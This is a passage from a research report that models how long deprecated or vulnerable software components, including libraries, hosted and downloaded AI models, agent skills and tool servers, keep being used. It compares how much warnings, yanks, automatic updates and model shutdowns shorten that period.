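| *d* = 30%, *h* = 6 months | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| *d* = 15%, *h* = 12 months | 58% | 36% | 18% |

In the first year, making active users leave faster helps more. By the fifth year nearly all of them have left, and almost all remaining use is by dormant users. A warning cannot do much about dormant users, because it works only if somebody reads it and then publishes a release or changes a setting. Even if a warning made every active user leave on the first day, the dormant 30% would remain.

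In the Rust data from Shu and colleagues, 69% of dependents were dormant, so a deprecation notice could not have reduced the number of dependents below 69% of its original level.

It is harder to tell how dormant the dormant users are. Two quite different splits fit Kumar's figures for LND:

- 23% of nodes never upgrade, and the others have a half-life of 58 days.
- Half of the nodes have a half-life of 343 days, and the other half have one of 33 days.

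Both splits leave 50% still in use after 88 days and 24% after a year, but after three years the first leaves 23% and the second only 5%. The second is more realistic for Lightning, because 1.4% of the nodes on versions more than a year out of date still moved to a newer one each week. The 343-day figure is based on that rate. But Lightning operators keep money in their nodes, so they have an unusually good reason to maintain them. The first split may be more accurate for a forgotten chatbot or a hobby project.

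### Dormant packages without running users

A package that gets no new releases may also have no users, but a registry doesn't show whether anyone still uses it. On the Lightning Network, a node's entry can stay in the public records after the node has gone offline, but Kumar could tell which nodes were still running. On the last day of the data, 2,689 LND nodes had an entry with a version older than 0.19, and only 434 of them (16%) were still running. These old versions accounted for 42.3% of LND nodes when every entry was counted, but 12.5% when only running nodes were counted.

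If the same 16% applied to the dormant Rust packages, and all the active ones had users, the dormant share would fall from 69% to

$$\frac{0.69 \cdot 0.16}{0.69 \cdot 0.16 + 0.31} \approx 26\%$$

A payment node is not much like a Rust package, so this shows only how large the correction could be. The error can also go the other way. If Hexo's maintainers had stopped working on it, it would count as one dormant package even if thousands of active blogs still used it.

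Users also differ in how much harm they can suffer. When LND's developers disclosed six flaws in August 2026, 14.9% of running nodes were on affected versions, but those nodes held only 6.4% of the money.

### New adopters

*S(t)* covers only the original users, but people can also start using a version after it is withdrawn. Total use is *S(t)* plus the newcomers who still use the version, both as shares of the original number of users. *S(t)* can therefore fall while the number of people at risk rises, as happened with the Rust libraries that had a deprecation notice.

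### Hosted models

Use of a hosted model ends when the provider shuts it down. Most developers keep using the model until close to that date, so how long use lasts depends largely on the notice period. Providers usually give two to six months' notice, and a cloud reseller may keep the model available for about four more. A year after the announcement, normally no one is still using it. The main exception is when a provider reverses a decision to retire a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

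Little of what is known about packages applies to models, except that people tend to wait until something breaks before they migrate. Code that names a retired model can remain after the model is shut down. At the pace of the first week, the late migrations that Kim measured would have a half-life of 51 days. The estimate rises to 66 days when based on the first month and 78 days when based on the first three months. The migration rate therefore falls over time here too, even though the applications may already be broken. However, none of them can get an unsafe answer from the old model.

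### Downloaded weights

No study has measured how long people keep using a downloaded model after its maker withdraws it, so this estimate relies on an analogy with software packages. As with packages, projects can go dormant while still using the old version, and nothing forces people to replace it. A package installer can bring in a newer version automatically, but it never replaces one model with another on its own. However, people often switch models because a better one has come out, which also removes the unsafe one.

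The low estimate is based on 30% of users being dormant and the rest switching with a half-life of six months. This leaves 48% of users still on the deprecated component after one year and 34% after two. The high estimate uses a dormant share of 70%, close to the figure for Rust packages, and a half-life for active users of 640 days, the median delay for copied source files. This leaves 90% after one year and 84% after two.

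Many people could be affected even at the low end of the estimates. If 1% of the 320,102 public services counted in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* used a particular withdrawn model, about 1,100 services would still be using it two years later.

### Copied templates and skills

Copied source files are the closest comparison for these. Judging by the study of vulnerable copied files, the dormant share is 16% if every changed copy counts as repaired, and 53% if only copies replaced by the exact corrected file count. If the active copies have a half-life of 640 days, 73–85% of all copies would still have the flaw after one year and 54–74% after two.

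The shorter record for skills agrees so far, since about 79% of copies had not been updated to match a change in their original. But the work involved may be different for skills. If agents start comparing skills with their originals automatically, the estimate will be much too high.

### Tool servers that users run themselves

Packages are a better guide to how long these servers stay in use, because many of the servers are installed as packages. Kraishan found that 73.1% of the version records in the official MCP registry list a package and 35.9% list a remote address, so some list both.

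If the maker publishes a fix, how long the flawed version stays in use depends on how many users start the server without specifying a version. Nobody has a good figure for this, so we assume that it is between 25% and 75% and that these users get the fix within weeks. We also assume that the other users update at the same rate as the exposed packages on PyPI at best and npm at worst. Under these assumptions, 11–51% of users remain on the flawed version after one year and 5–35% after two. The 24% of LND nodes left after a year falls inside the one-year range, which mildly supports the estimate because those are also servers that people run themselves.

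When no fix has been published, as with Anthropic's Postgres server, users have to find a replacement. If they switch as rarely as npm projects removed abandoned packages (5–18%), and half of the removals come in the first year, 91–97% of users would remain after one year and 82–95% after two. These figures don't include new adopters, who would add to the total.

### Remote tool servers

A flaw in a remote server lasts until the operator updates the server or takes it offline. Wang and colleagues' two checks give rough monthly rates of 2.6–6.4% for updates and 3.8–11% for servers that became unreachable. If both rates stayed constant, 11–46% of flawed servers would still be online and unfixed after one year, and 1–21% after two. Of the servers still online after one year, 45–73% would be unfixed.

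The main weakness of these estimates is that they assume constant rates, while the rates for the packages and the Lightning nodes both fell over time. The two-year figures are probably too low, unless operators install security fixes much sooner than they adopted the new protocol.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found much faster turnover. Padilla confirmed 464 remote servers in one scan in July 2026 and could no longer find 41.6% of them 72 hours later. At that rate, fewer than 1% would last a month, while 89% of the working servers that Wang and colleagues checked were still reachable after a month. Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, so the sample probably included many short-lived tests, and some of the missing servers may have come back. This rate of loss therefore can't be used to calculate a half-life for servers that people depend on.

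### The estimates together

The table gives the share of original users, copies or servers still on the unsafe version, with the rougher ranges rounded. For libraries, it combines the registry means with Kumar's one-year figure for LND.

| Component | After one year | After two years | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library with a fix that users must install themselves | 24–68% | 14–47% | Measured, but only roughly comparable |
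| Hosted model | Normally 0% | Normally 0% | Measured from the providers' dates |
| Downloaded weights | 50–90% | 35–85% | Analogy with packages and copied files |
| Copied template or skill | 75–85% | 55–75% | Analogy with copied files |
| Tool server run by the user, with a fix | 10–50% | 5–35% | Analogy with packages |
| Tool server run by the user, without a fix | 90–97% | 80–95% | Analogy with abandoned packages |
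| Remote tool server | 10–45% | 1–20% | One month of measurements, extended |

The ranges come from varying the inputs and are not confidence intervals. A single popular component could easily fall outside them.

### What each intervention changes

The model for comparing interventions starts with 100 users of an unsafe library version. As in the first row of the earlier table, 30 of them are dormant and never leave, and the other 70 have a half-life of 12 months. The Rust libraries with a notice gained 24 new dependents for every 100 they already had. If the notice deterred 31% of newcomers, the most that the before-and-after figures suggest, the libraries would have gained 35 without it. The model assumes that these newcomers arrive over two years.

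| Intervention | What changes in the model | Original users after one year | After two years | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 65 | 48 | 35 |
| Warning | *h* falls to 7.6 months at best, and fewer people arrive | 53–65 | 38–48 | 24–35 |
| Yank of every release | Nearly all active users leave, and almost nobody arrives | 30–37 | 30–37 | About 0 |
| Deletion | The same as a yank at best, but nobody has measured it | 30 or more | 30 or more | Few |
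| Automatic update of a library | 70% of active users move at once | 41 | 35 | Few |
| Program that updates itself | Both groups move | 7 | 2 | Few |
| Shutdown of a hosted model | Everybody leaves on one date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-case estimate for a warning assumes the 58% higher removal rate that Miller and colleagues found for npm packages with an announcement. A study of Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, suggests a similar effect. According to Kumar, contacting the owners of vulnerable servers directly raised patching by about half in that study.

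Public warnings had less effect on the Lightning Network. Of the 12 security flaw disclosures Kumar could test, only the Core Lightning disclosures of July 2026 clearly sped up upgrades. Among nodes just one version behind the fix, the share upgrading each week rose from 1.8% to 6.8%, which amounts to about 25 upgrades per 100 nodes over four weeks instead of 7. The rate hardly changed among nodes further behind. Two months after the August disclosure of the six LND flaws, 71% of the nodes exposed that day were still running an affected version, 10% had upgraded and the rest had gone offline.

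Operators did upgrade some of those neglected nodes when a software platform released an update. Many operators install their node software through such a platform, for example Umbrel, an app store for home servers, or BTCPay Server, a payment system for shops. When BTCPay asked its users to install a security update of its own, 114 LND nodes were upgraded in about a day, including 48 that had previously skipped at least one version. Most of the upgrades among the oldest Core Lightning nodes also came in the two days after that release. The three largest waves of LND upgrades, with 262 to 385 nodes each, followed new releases on Umbrel. In the model, a platform can turn some dormant users into active ones, which a warning from the original maintainers rarely does.

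The yank row assumes that every active user hits a failed build within a year, which is optimistic for applications with a lockfile. The range allows for up to 10% of active users staying on the yanked version, which is the upper limit from the Rust data.

Automatic updates have two rows because a floating version range brings in a new version only when somebody reinstalls the software, while a program that updates itself doesn't need a reinstall. The 70% is the share of npm projects that got a security fix through a floating range, and the estimate assumes that dormant users never reinstall. The figures of 7 and 2 for self-updating programs come from Chrome and assume that its unpatched share kept halving every 201 days, the time it took to fall from 10% to 5%.

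Floating ranges also reduce the number of users exposed in the first place. Rahman and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.57 for ranges that accept minor releases. If that ratio held for the whole group, about 57 users would start out exposed instead of 100, but it can't be used as the rate at which users leave.

The provider mostly decides when a hosted model is retired. Estimates of how much a longer notice period helps customers vary. When Kim added Google's models, assuming a year's notice for full releases, the estimated effect of notice shrank from −1.36 to −0.95. With the smaller estimate, extending the notice from 60 to 180 days would bring forward about 15 migrations in every 100, rather than 25. In either case, the unsafe model would stay available four months longer.

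### Which assumptions matter most

Whether a fix exists makes the largest difference. For a tool server that people run themselves, the estimate is 5–35% still exposed after two years if a fix exists and 80–95% if none does. Any plausible change to the effect of a warning would make a much smaller difference.

The estimate also depends on the dormant share. If the active half-life is 12 months, 77% of users remain after two years with a dormant share of 69%, and about 45% remain with the corrected share of 26%. Both shares describe the same Rust packages and differ only in how many of the silent packages are counted as still having users.

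The active half-life matters about as much at first. If 30% of users are dormant, 34% of all users remain after two years with an active half-life of six months, and 65% remain with one of 24 months. After five years, it matters more whether dormant users leave at all. If dormant users have a half-life of three years, the 32% in the first row of the earlier table falls to 12%.

What researchers count can also change the result. Kumar found a group of up to 1,781 small LND nodes that seemed to belong to one operator and upgraded together. Counting them separately would have cut the time for LND 0.20 to reach half of the nodes from 79 days to 45. One company running thousands of copies of a model or tool server could distort a survey of AI components in the same way.
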